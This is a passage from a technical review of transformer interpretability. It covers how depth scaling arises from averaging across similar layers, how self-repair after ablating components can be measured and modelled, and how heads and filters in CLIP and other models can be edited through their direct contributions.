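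The paper measured all 16 models only after they had finished training. Its results therefore don't show whether components become more diverse as a model learns, let alone whether training gives them separate functions.

### Three ways to use depth

A different approach is to ask what happens to a model's internal state from one layer to the next. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish three ways in which a network might use its layers:

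- In compositional assembly, each layer builds on the last to produce a more abstract result, for example going from grammar to meaning to reasoning.
- In procedural assembly, the layers take small steps along one smooth path, as a computer does when it solves a differential equation numerically.
- In ensemble averaging, many layers do roughly the same job with different errors, which partly cancel in the sum.

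Compositional assembly predicts that easy tokens need fewer layers, so their state should stop changing early. It also predicts that a deeper model has the same early layers as a shallower one and adds new kinds of processing after them. The other two hypotheses predict that a deeper model divides the same work into smaller steps.

Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, an open model with 24 layers, and measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while the layers in between made much smaller turns of similar size. For 99.6% of tokens, the angles resembled a reference pattern in which every middle layer turns the residual stream by about 26 degrees. For the other 0.4%, mostly tokens at the start of a document, the residual stream stopped changing early. In Pythia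 models with more layers, each middle layer turned it less on average, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar pattern by comparing two models. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new kinds of processing, some of its layers should have had no good match.

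Liu and colleagues compared the directions of successive updates to decide between the two remaining options. On a smooth path, neighboring layers should write in similar directions. The correlation was weak in Pythia, which favors averaging, but they did not consider this decisive because they had no reference for how weak it should be.

They therefore also looked at how the loss depends on depth. They fitted the formula

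loss = *a* / *m*^α + *b* / *ℓ*^β + *c* / *D*^γ + *L*₀

where *m* is the model's width, *ℓ* its number of layers, *D* the amount of training data, and *L*₀ the loss that remains however large the first three become. The data were 203 measurements from the Chinchilla models, a set of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to study the effects of size. The fitted depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3. It changed to 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left the first and last layers out of the count. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

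The formula fits well, with an average error of 0.4%, but Liu and colleagues proposed its form instead of deriving it. The depth exponent is less certain than the overall fit because depth grew roughly as the 0.67 power of width in the Chinchilla models, so the width and depth terms usually shrink together and are hard to separate.

### Why averaging gives an inverse law

An exponent near 1 is appealing because averaging predicts it. Suppose each of *ℓ* layers writes 1/*ℓ* of the required change plus an independent error of size 1/*ℓ*. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is only about √*ℓ* times the size of one layer's error, or √*ℓ* · 1/*ℓ* = 1/√*ℓ*. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the total error, so the added loss is proportional to 1/*ℓ*.

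Liu and colleagues checked this in small residual networks without attention. They trained "student" networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate the output of a 128-layer "teacher" network with random weights. In one version, all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, which makes its internal path smooth. The students' exponent was near 1 early in training and near 3 once they had converged. In the other version, every teacher layer had its own random weights, so there was no smooth path to follow, and the exponent stayed near 1. These students' layers also made turns of equal size in weakly correlated directions, much like the middle layers of Pythia.

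The experiment shows that averaging can produce the pattern seen in language models, and that fully trained procedural assembly probably does not. It does not rule out other mechanisms, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The students' task also favored averaging, because a long series of random transformations has little structure to divide up, whereas language has far more.

In October 2026, the same group (Peng, Liu and colleagues) published a follow-up, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, on why layers would become similar. Their simplified models received a list of example vectors with numerical labels, followed by a new vector. The correct answer was the average label of the two examples most similar to the new vector. Every attention layer read the same unchanged examples, and the output was proportional to the average of what the layers retrieved.

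With ordinary attention, which uses a softmax to concentrate on a few positions, the error fell toward a floor, and the gap above that floor shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of layers. This held for every data distribution tested. Without the softmax, the models stopped improving after one or two layers because they could not single out the relevant examples. In the softmax models, every layer could learn to find those examples, so the layers did the same job with different errors.

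Peng and colleagues split the error in a way that clarifies what diversity measures. Let *A* be the average squared error of a single layer, and let *C* be the average product of two different layers' errors. Squaring the average of *L* errors gives *L* squares and *L*(*L* − 1) products, all divided by *L*². Hence

error = *A*/*L* + (1 − 1/*L*) · *C* = *C* + (*A* − *C*)/*L*

Here *C* is the error that the layers share, which averaging cannot remove. The difference *A* − *C* measures how much they disagree. By the earlier identity, diversity is *A* minus the error, so it equals (1 − 1/*L*)(*A* − *C*). If *A* is 5 and *C* is 1, averaging four layers gives an error of 2 and a diversity of 3, and averaging forty gives 1.1 and 3.9. Diversity is high in both cases even though all the layers do the same thing.

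The split implies that error falls as 1/*L* only if *A* and *C* settle at constant values as the model gets deeper, which they did in these experiments. This assumption is less natural for real transformers, where each layer changes what the next one reads. When Peng and colleagues let the layers update the examples, extra depth still helped if the answer was an average over two examples, but not if it was an average over sixteen.

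### Which layers depend on each other

Similar angles do not show whether one layer relies on another's output. Csordás and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured the largest relative change in what each later layer wrote.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed the output of later layers considerably, so the early layers appear to build on one another. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it, although it affected the final prediction about as much. It also had almost no effect on later tokens, unless the skipped layer was one of a few at the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction, and that each layer there works largely independently of the others.

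If depth served to combine intermediate results, harder problems should rely more on later layers. The researchers found instead that the influential layers were at about the same depth across the difficulty levels of a set of competition math problems, and across questions that required different numbers of reasoning steps. They used only 20 examples for each level, but found no trend toward later layers.

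The second half of Llama therefore looks more like an ordinary ensemble than the first half does. This complicates Liu and colleagues' account, in which averaging covers nearly all the middle layers. Layers in the first half may well make small changes of similar size, but they use each other's outputs, so their errors are not independent.

Independence among the layers in the second half would help an editor, because a layer's total effect should then be close to its direct contribution. This fits McGrath and colleagues' finding that the two effects correlated poorly except in late layers. But a small relative change in a later layer's output can still matter. If that layer writes a large vector, changing it by a few percent in the direction of the answer could offset much of what the skipped layer would have added.

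### Diverse errors and similar jobs

*Diversity of Transformer Layers* reports that good models have diverse layers, while Liu and colleagues report that most layers are similar. Both can be right, because the first paper compares layers on a single input, while Liu and colleagues compare what the layers do across many inputs.

The ten layers of a hypothetical model together add 10 to the score of an insulting word. In a shared arrangement, each layer adds 1 on average, with an error of +3 or −3 on each prompt. On a typical prompt, five layers add 4 and the other five add −2, but which layers add 4 changes from prompt to prompt. In a concentrated arrangement, one layer adds the whole 10 and the rest add nothing.

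| Arrangement | Contributions | Total | Diversity | Total after deleting one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Five of 4, five of −2 | 10 | 9 | 6 or 12 |
| Concentrated | One of 10, nine of 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 or 10 |

Diversity again does not distinguish the two arrangements. In the concentrated arrangement, deleting the right layer removes the insult and changes nothing else if that layer is inactive on other prompts. In the shared arrangement, no single deletion removes the insult. Deleting *k* layers lowers the total by *k* on average, so the behavior fades gradually, much as accuracy did when Veit and colleagues deleted more and more blocks. Deleting enough layers to remove the insult also removes everything else those layers did.

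Tolerance to deletion is therefore a bad sign for targeted editing. Deleting one layer does little damage because other layers do the same work, and those layers will also keep producing any behavior that an editor wants to remove.

The layers that differ most from the rest are at the ends of the network. In Pythia, the first and last layers make large turns whatever the model's depth, and Csordás and colleagues report that earlier studies of skipping and swapping layers found these layers to be the most sensitive. In OPT, another family of open models, Liu and colleagues suspect that the last few layers form a distinct group. These layers are easy to locate and clearly do something different from the rest, but processing nearly every token depends on them, so changing one to suppress a single behavior would risk affecting all the others.

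Liu and colleagues also allow for a weaker kind of specialization, in which the middle layers form groups that each do one job by averaging across their layers. They repeated an experiment on how Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They first disrupted the building's name, then restored the original state at one position and layer at a time. Restoration helped most in two separate groups of layers, an early one at the name and a later one near the end of the prompt. Within each group, the effect varied from layer to layer and was not clearly located in any one of them. If this is typical, it makes more sense to edit a group of layers than a single layer.

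Measurements of whole layers could also hide finer specialization, because a layer contains many attention heads and thousands of neurons. Researchers have found specialized heads in image models. An average over two million tokens also wouldn't reveal a component that matters for only a few hundred of them, and a rare unwanted behavior might depend on such a component.

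## Removing one component and watching the others respond

Redundancy is one reason deleting a layer may do little damage. Another is self-repair, in which later components change their outputs and partly compensate for the missing layer.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this response for single attention heads. Their procedure has four steps:

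1. Run the model on a text and record the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token.
2. Run the model on the same text again, but replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which usually contributes almost nothing to the correct token.
3. Record how far the correct token's logit falls.
4. Subtract this fall from the direct contribution. The difference is the self-repair.

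Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when we ablate the head. Self-repair is the difference, 0.3. If the logit fell by 0.7 instead, self-repair would be −0.2, which means that later components depended on the head's output and contributed less without it. Because the logit is a sum, the 0.3 must equal the total change in the direct contributions of later heads and MLP layers, plus the effect of the new normalization scale.

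Different kinds of response can produce the same amount of self-repair, as McGrath and colleagues showed with a toy model. Suppose an early component adds 2 to the logit of an insulting word. If a later component always subtracts whatever the early one adds, deleting the early one leaves the logit unchanged. The logit also stays unchanged if the later component is a backup that writes nothing until the early one is missing and then adds 2 itself. Self-repair is 2 in both cases. But the cancelling pair never promoted the word, whereas with a backup the word is still promoted until an editor removes both components.

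### From layers to heads and neurons

McGrath and colleagues found signs of both kinds in their 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter model. They ablated each layer on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In their main example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made the heads of layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Several late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

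The size of the response was fairly regular. At layer 23, a linear fit on the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variation in the later response between prompts. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the reason models learn to do so. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break a component, which would reward robustness.

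Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was much less regular on ordinary text than on facts. They ablated every head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of its training data, and tested several other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. When they ablated a single head, the other components could make up for only a small part of its direct contribution on one token, yet overcompensate on another, so that the correct token's logit rose. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and follows no simple rule.

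One cause they identified is the final normalization. Let ρ be its scale before the ablation and ρ′ the scale afterwards, and let *d* be the head's direct contribution. If no later component responds and the replacement output contributes nothing, then

change in logit = (ρ/ρ′ − 1) · logit − (ρ/ρ′) · *d*

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, *d* is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the scale so that ρ/ρ′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale accounts for almost all the self-repair in the earlier example. Rushing and Nanda estimated that, across models, normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. The estimate is rough because this fraction was so extreme on some tokens that they capped it between 0 and 100%.

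A few MLP neurons accounted for another part of the response. When an earlier head in Llama 7B was ablated, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer often restored at least 10% of the head's contribution on the tokens where that head had contributed most. In Pythia-160M, most such neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The responsive neurons differed between prompts, and none was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an editor could not prevent the response by removing one neuron.

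### Heads that lower the favored token

The best-understood case of opposition is copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023. A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Heads called name movers attend to Mary and raise that name's logit. A later copy-suppression head attends back to whichever name the model already predicts and lowers that name's logit. Without the name movers' contribution to its input, the suppressing head attends about equally to both names, so ablating the name movers also weakens the suppression.

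Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, calculated how much of self-repair comes from this. They measured the gap between the logits of the two names and split the repair into weaker suppression, changes in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalization. In GPT-2 XL, suppression lowered the intact model's gap by 0.41 logits. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads (their term for heads that fetch the name) triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of this, changes in other components for 0.51, and normalization for 0.14.

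They then compared six Pythia models after removing a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models, in logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Self-repair | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Fall in the gap | −0.05 (a slight rise) | 0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The larger model had little suppression to remove, and its other heads also responded much less. Gupta and colleagues propose that small models overshoot, favoring the right name too strongly partway through the layers. Suppression might exist to correct this. In the four smaller models, the gap in favor of the right name peaked partway through the layers and then shrank, while in the two largest it was widest at the output. Overshoot and suppression broadly developed together during training, which is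 consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

If the trend holds for other behaviors, direct contributions should predict the effects of edits better in large models than in small ones. So far the evidence covers one task in two model families, Pythia and OPT. In the same study, Gupta and colleagues also found that self-repair occurs after changes to the weights themselves, which a targeted edit would make, as well as after temporary ablations. When they rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to four bits, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the gap shrank by only 0.54. They deliberately chose a poor rounding method to get a large effect.

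### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent irregularity comes from how researchers ablate components. Deleting a component gives only one measurement, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion. They therefore varied how much of a component's signal they removed.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on judging statements true or false. For each model, they used roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements that differed in one detail and measured the margin, the logit gap between the right verdict and the wrong one. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a little over half of the total effect.

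Let *m* be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements of a pair, and let Δ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to a value *v* then amounts to the dose

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model was given, and at λ = −1 it has its value for the other statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the current statement and 1 on the other, so that *m* is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting it to zero gives a dose of λ = −2, which pushes the neuron past its value for the other statement instead of just removing the signal. If the two activations were 3 and 2, setting the neuron to zero would give a dose of −5, so the same ablation can be a very different intervention on different prompts.

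At each dose, the researchers measured what later neurons and parts of attention heads contributed to the margin. They gave the later part the activation it would have on the other statement, with the core changed by a matching amount, and recorded how far the margin fell. This contribution *E* was close to a straight line in the dose:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes at the neutral dose, and γ is its fixed response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

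For example, the fitted line for one neuron in layer 27 of Qwen is *E* = −1.78 − 1.16λ on true statements. The line gives −2.9 logits in the intact model, −1.8 at the neutral dose and −0.6 after a full swap, where the measured value was −0.5. An ablation study would record this change as more than two logits of repair, although the neuron worked against the correct verdict at all three doses.

The researchers examined 81 such parts downstream of the cores, choosing those whose weights promote or suppress words about truth or falsity. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) followed the law. A part counted as following the law if its γ was reliably different from zero, even if a line did not fit the data well. The high share of counterweights may also reflect how the researchers selected the parts.

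In a separate test of the response's shape, straight lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variation in new measurements at ½ and −½. Slightly curved lines predicted the new measurements better, so the response is smooth and nearly proportional but not exactly linear. Outside the natural range of −1 to 1, the response usually levels off, and only 10 of the 68 parts stayed on their lines beyond a full swap.

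One can partly predict the response from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the vectors through which each later part reads the residual stream. The better the match, the larger γ tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match indicates which parts will respond most, but one still has to intervene to learn whether they oppose or reinforce the core.

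In three models, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the components that most strongly offset the change. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%, because they deleted components, which usually shrinks the residual stream, while this experiment swapped one activation for another, which need not shrink it.

The method also worked on the name task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads that could respond to a change in two name movers followed the law, all with a negative γ. The largest response, seven times the next largest, came from the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues had identified. This supports the account on a task and heads that other researchers had chosen. But the main evidence comes from a single true/false question, read at one token, with doses inside the natural range. Nobody has shown that the law holds for longer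 answers or for behaviors such as insulting the user.

### Looking for backups after a first removal

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components might do nothing until another one fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, designed a search for such backups. They measure how much ablating a head changes the model's output, remove a chosen first set of heads, and measure again. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

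score = effect with the first set removed − effect with the first set present

They prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model can always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Neither does anything in the intact model, so the difference appears only after the first component is removed.

In GPT-2 Small, removing three name mover heads reduced the gap between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The new score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score no longer worked for identifying these backups.

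They also tested whether the heads with the highest scores caused the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their original outputs to stop them responding. The gap fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. The method's scores agreed in direction with measured repair in eleven of twelve other tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. The method beat a random choice of heads in all eight models tested outside the GPT-2 family, but it beat the simpler method of choosing heads already known to do a similar job in only five of them.

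Ahmad and colleagues' term "counterweight" covers heads that help more after a removal as well as heads that work against the right answer. For example, a head with *E* = 0.3 − 0.1λ contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 at the neutral dose, so its γ is negative although it helps throughout. The backups in GPT-2 Small can therefore be called counterweights even though they already favored the right name before the removal. An editor can detect both kinds of head with small doses, but a completely dormant backup would show up only in a search like Gong and colleagues'.

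### Opposition without any ablation

If self-repair comes largely from existing opposition, that opposition should also appear on ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers write over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' vectors was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed accordingly.

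This pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, then grew stronger despite weight decay. It was missing in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suspect dropout may be the reason. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which dropout penalized contributions that cancel. But GPT-2 Small has a strong copy-suppression head, so dropout evidently does not prevent all opposition between components.

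One can interpret counterweights as the transformer's version of negatively correlated ensemble members, which joint training allows to cancel each other, as in learner collusion. None of these studies tested this interpretation, and the comparison is imperfect because a counterweight, unlike an ensemble member, responds to the component it opposes. This opposition may also be useful. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context.

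### Allowing for the response in an edit

A predictable response would be much easier to handle than an unpredictable one, because an editor could include it in the calculation. Suppose a component adds 2 logits to an insulting word, and later components subtract 0.6 in proportion to what the first one writes. Leaving normalization aside, removing the first component would lower the insult's logit by 1.4. An editor who wanted to lower it by 1 and counted only the direct contribution would halve the component's output, but that would lower the logit by only 0.7. To allow for the later components, the editor would need to cut the output by about 71%.

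None of these studies used measured responses to plan a lasting edit in this way. A forecast based on those responses would be most reliable for moderate changes, since setting a neuron to zero can push it well outside the range where the response is nearly linear. It would also predict only the average effect, because Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of pairs, and Rushing and Nanda found large differences between individual tokens.

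Another problem is that the effects of editing several components do not simply add up. In the models with two core neurons, small changes to both at once produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to each change alone. In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Anyone planning to edit several components therefore has to measure the response to changing them together.

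## Deleting or reweighting components by their direct contributions

An editor can avoid self-repair by running the model as usual and subtracting an unwanted component's direct contribution after the last layer. No later component can compensate for the change, so apart from normalization, the output changes by exactly the amount the residual sum implies. Many of the strongest results for the additive approach come from such edits, mostly in models that classify images.

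### Splitting an image representation by head

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that converts images to vectors and another that converts sentences to vectors in the same space. To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each possible class and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. The image network is often a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and treats them as tokens. An extra token gathers information from the patches, and a matrix *P* maps its final residual stream into the shared space.

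Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image's vector into one part per component. Let *c*ᵢ be what component *i* adds at the extra token, and let *t*ₖ be the text vector of class *k*, scaled to length 1. With the final normalization held at its recorded value,

*r* = *P*(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

score(*k*) = *t*ₖ · *r* / |*r*|

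The length |*r*| and the normalization scale are the same for all classes, so the direct contributions that remain after a deletion determine exactly which class scores highest.

The researchers used open reproductions of CLIP in three sizes, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H. They tested which direct contributions mattered by replacing them with their averages over the ImageNet photographs. Replacing the contributions of all MLP layers lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing those of all attention layers except the last four also made little difference. MLP layers can still have important indirect effects, which the same researchers later studied in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*.

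Each head's contribution lies in the same space as the text, so one can label it with sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues started with 3,498 image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT, and recorded a head's contributions on many images. They found the description whose direction the contributions varied most along, removed that direction from the contributions and the other descriptions, and repeated the search. For one head in ViT-L, the first three descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads specialized in colors, letters, places or the number of objects.

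As a check, they kept only the part of each late head's contribution that lay along 60 chosen descriptions and replaced everything else with averages. ViT-L still classified 72.8% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. Some heads had no clear theme, though, and some may have one only in combination with other heads.

### Removing the background from photographs of birds

Waterbirds is a test set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and CLIP often mistakes a landbird on a water background for a waterbird. The usual measure is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

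Gandelsman and colleagues picked the heads whose labels described locations and replaced their direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads and kept the best of five attempts. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before | Location heads deleted | Random heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
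| ViT-H | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

In ViT-L this edit was close to ideal. Accuracy on waterbirds over land also rose, from 66.2% to 77.8%, and accuracy on the two groups with matching backgrounds changed by at most one point. The other models improved less and lost more accuracy elsewhere. Accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 86.1% to 80.5% in ViT-B and from 69.8% to 62.3% in ViT-H, although overall accuracy rose by about seven points in both.

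Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated the deletion in *Debiasing CLIP*. ViT-L improved from 44.5% to 61.8%, a smaller gain than in the original study, while ViT-B and ViT-H improved by 13 and 8 points, slightly more than in the original. The result therefore replicates, but ViT-L stands out less.

The same method lowered accuracy on the hard subset of CounterAnimal, a data set of photographs of 45 kinds of animals. It fell in all three models, for example from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L. Deleting background heads should have helped on this subset, because its backgrounds tend to mislead CLIP.

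One possible reason is that a label such as "places" covers heads that do different things. Yeo and colleagues searched for the harmful heads automatically, by comparing heads' direct contributions on mismatched images that CLIP misclassified with those on mismatched images it classified correctly. In Waterbirds, this picked out heads that linked the background to the kind of bird. Deleting these heads damaged CLIP's ability to name the background much less than deleting the heads that encoded the background itself did. Someone who selects heads by their text labels cannot easily tell the two kinds apart, and may delete knowledge that the model needs for other tasks.

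Yeo and colleagues raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 74.6% by deleting the linking heads and amplifying bird features in other heads. The method improved accuracy on CounterAnimal slightly, to 66.3%. They could not separate the heads this way for gender bias, because the same heads encoded a person's gender and linked it to occupation.

It is also unclear how much the heads matter. In the same comparison, a method that adjusts only the text vectors reached 73.3% in ViT-L without locating any heads, though worst-group accuracy fell to 18.1% in ViT-H. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that removing background concepts directly from the final image vector of a smaller CLIP model improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. If the background has its own direction in the final vector, one can remove it there without knowing which head added it.

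*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) provides evidence that the effects of deleting several heads can add up. It tested all 144 heads of a CLIP model on matching images with text. Deleting the most harmful head raised average recall by up to 1.2%, and deleting all the heads individually identified as harmful raised it further.

### Estimating effects from random ablations

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces a more empirical method, COAR (component attribution via regression), which estimates what each component does by ablating many random subsets of components.

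For a given input, they set the weights of a random 5% or so of the components to zero, run the damaged model, and record the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. After repeating this tens of thousands of times, they fit a linear formula:

estimated margin = *b* + sum of *w*ᵢ over the components left intact

The score *w*ᵢ estimates an average total effect rather than a direct contribution, because the whole damaged model runs each time. A sum of these scores is not guaranteed to fit the model's outputs.

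The researchers tested the formula on new random ablations. The components were filters (small pattern detectors) in the image networks and single rows or blocks of rows of weight matrices in the language models.

| Model and task | Components | Share ablated | Correlation with measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 |
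| GPT-2, children's stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.65 means the formula accounts for roughly 42% of the variation between ablations. That is far from exact, but better than adding up the effects of single ablations, which gave a correlation of 0.34 for the same ResNet-50.

Redundancy is one reason that ablating random groups works better than ablating single components. Suppose the margin is 2 as long as at least one of two components works, and 0 if both are missing. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so single ablations give both a score of zero. If we independently ablate each component 10% of the time, removing one matters only when the other is also missing, and the regression gives each a score of 0.2. These scores show that both components matter, but their sum predicts a loss of only 0.4 from deleting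 the pair, when the real loss is 2.

To plan an edit, Shah and colleagues score each component on target inputs, where the output should change, and on reference inputs, where it should not. They then delete the components whose scores differ most reliably between the two groups. They often needed only ten or twenty examples per group. The table shows accuracy on the images each edit was meant to affect.

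| Goal | Model | Components deleted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | ResNet-50 | 8 | 66% | 20% |
| Recognize waterbirds over land | ResNet-50 | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Recognize blond hair on men | ResNet-50 | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a planted blue square that signals "airplane" | ResNet-18 | 25 | 37% | 84% |
| Ignore misleading words added to a photograph | CLIP ViT-B | 300 | 51% | 89% |

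The side effects were mostly small. The edit for blond men lowered overall test accuracy by 5%, while deleting the filters that responded to the blue square changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most one point. The CLIP edit was made with computer-generated text, but it also raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on photographs of objects with real misleading labels. Deleting filters could also correct individual mistakes. Removing three made ResNet-50 recognize a ballpoint pen it had mistaken for a keyboard, and the other images whose margins changed most also showed pen-like objects.

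These results are impressive for a method that only deletes components, but they do not show that the formula can predict the size of an edit's effect. Shah and colleagues fitted it to random sets of about 1,100 filters in ResNet-50, whereas the edits removed 3 to 210 filters with extreme scores. For several edits, they used the formula to choose what to delete but decided how much to delete by checking accuracy on a separate set of images. They made all five kinds of edits in image models, and for GPT-2 and Phi-2 they tested only the formula's predictions about random ablations.

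### Keeping a few heads, or a few directions within them

If only some heads are relevant to a task, deleting all the others might improve performance. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) tried this with two CLIP-like models on ten image data sets. They kept the direct contributions of the 5% of heads that were most accurate individually and set everything else to zero, including all MLP contributions.

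In OpenCLIP-L, average accuracy rose from 70% to 73%. Keeping a random 5% of heads gave 33%, so the choice of heads mattered. Accuracy improved on three data sets, most of all on handwritten digits, where it rose from 54% to 85%. It fell slightly on six others, which included general scenes and textures. A small group of heads can apparently account for nearly all of the model's accuracy on many tasks, but the rest of the sum lowers accuracy on only some of them.

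Basile and colleagues then described each head's output by its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most. In some heads the first direction captured nearly everything that the text labels described, while in others the role was spread over several directions. Some roles were recognizable across data sets. For example, a head that specialized in numbers responded strongly to both handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers.

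Their editing method, ResiDual, keeps all the directions but changes their strength. If **u** is a component's contribution, **μ** its average, and **φ**ⱼ its principal directions, the method replaces **u** with

**u**′ = sum over *j* of λⱼ · [**φ**ⱼ · (**u** − **μ**)] **φ**ⱼ

and adds up the new contributions. The weights λⱼ are learned from labeled images. A weight of 0 deletes a direction, and a weight above 1 amplifies it.

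With this change, OpenCLIP-L's average accuracy rose from 70% to 92%, close to the result of retraining the whole image network. A version restricted to the main directions of attention heads reached 91% with about 13,000 learned weights, while an ordinary linear map applied to the final vector used 590,000 to reach the same accuracy.

Reweighting only the principal directions of the final vector, the most informative comparison for the additive approach, gave 84%. The gap was wider on house numbers, where reweighting the final vector gave 64% and reweighting the separate components gave 86%. Once a model has added its components together, a useful signal can lie in the same direction as an irrelevant one, and no later rescaling can separate them. Reweighting the components before adding them avoids this problem.

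ResiDual makes a model better at one task, which is a different goal from removing one behavior. Basile and colleagues tested each reweighted model only on the task they had tuned it for, so their results do not show how reweighting affected its other abilities. They also expect the method to fail when no component already carries the relevant information.

### Components of language models that beat the full model

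Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, applied the same idea to language models. They prompted four models with three or four solved examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, followed by a new case. They then treated each attention head and MLP layer as a separate classifier and took the label it directly contributed to most as its answer.

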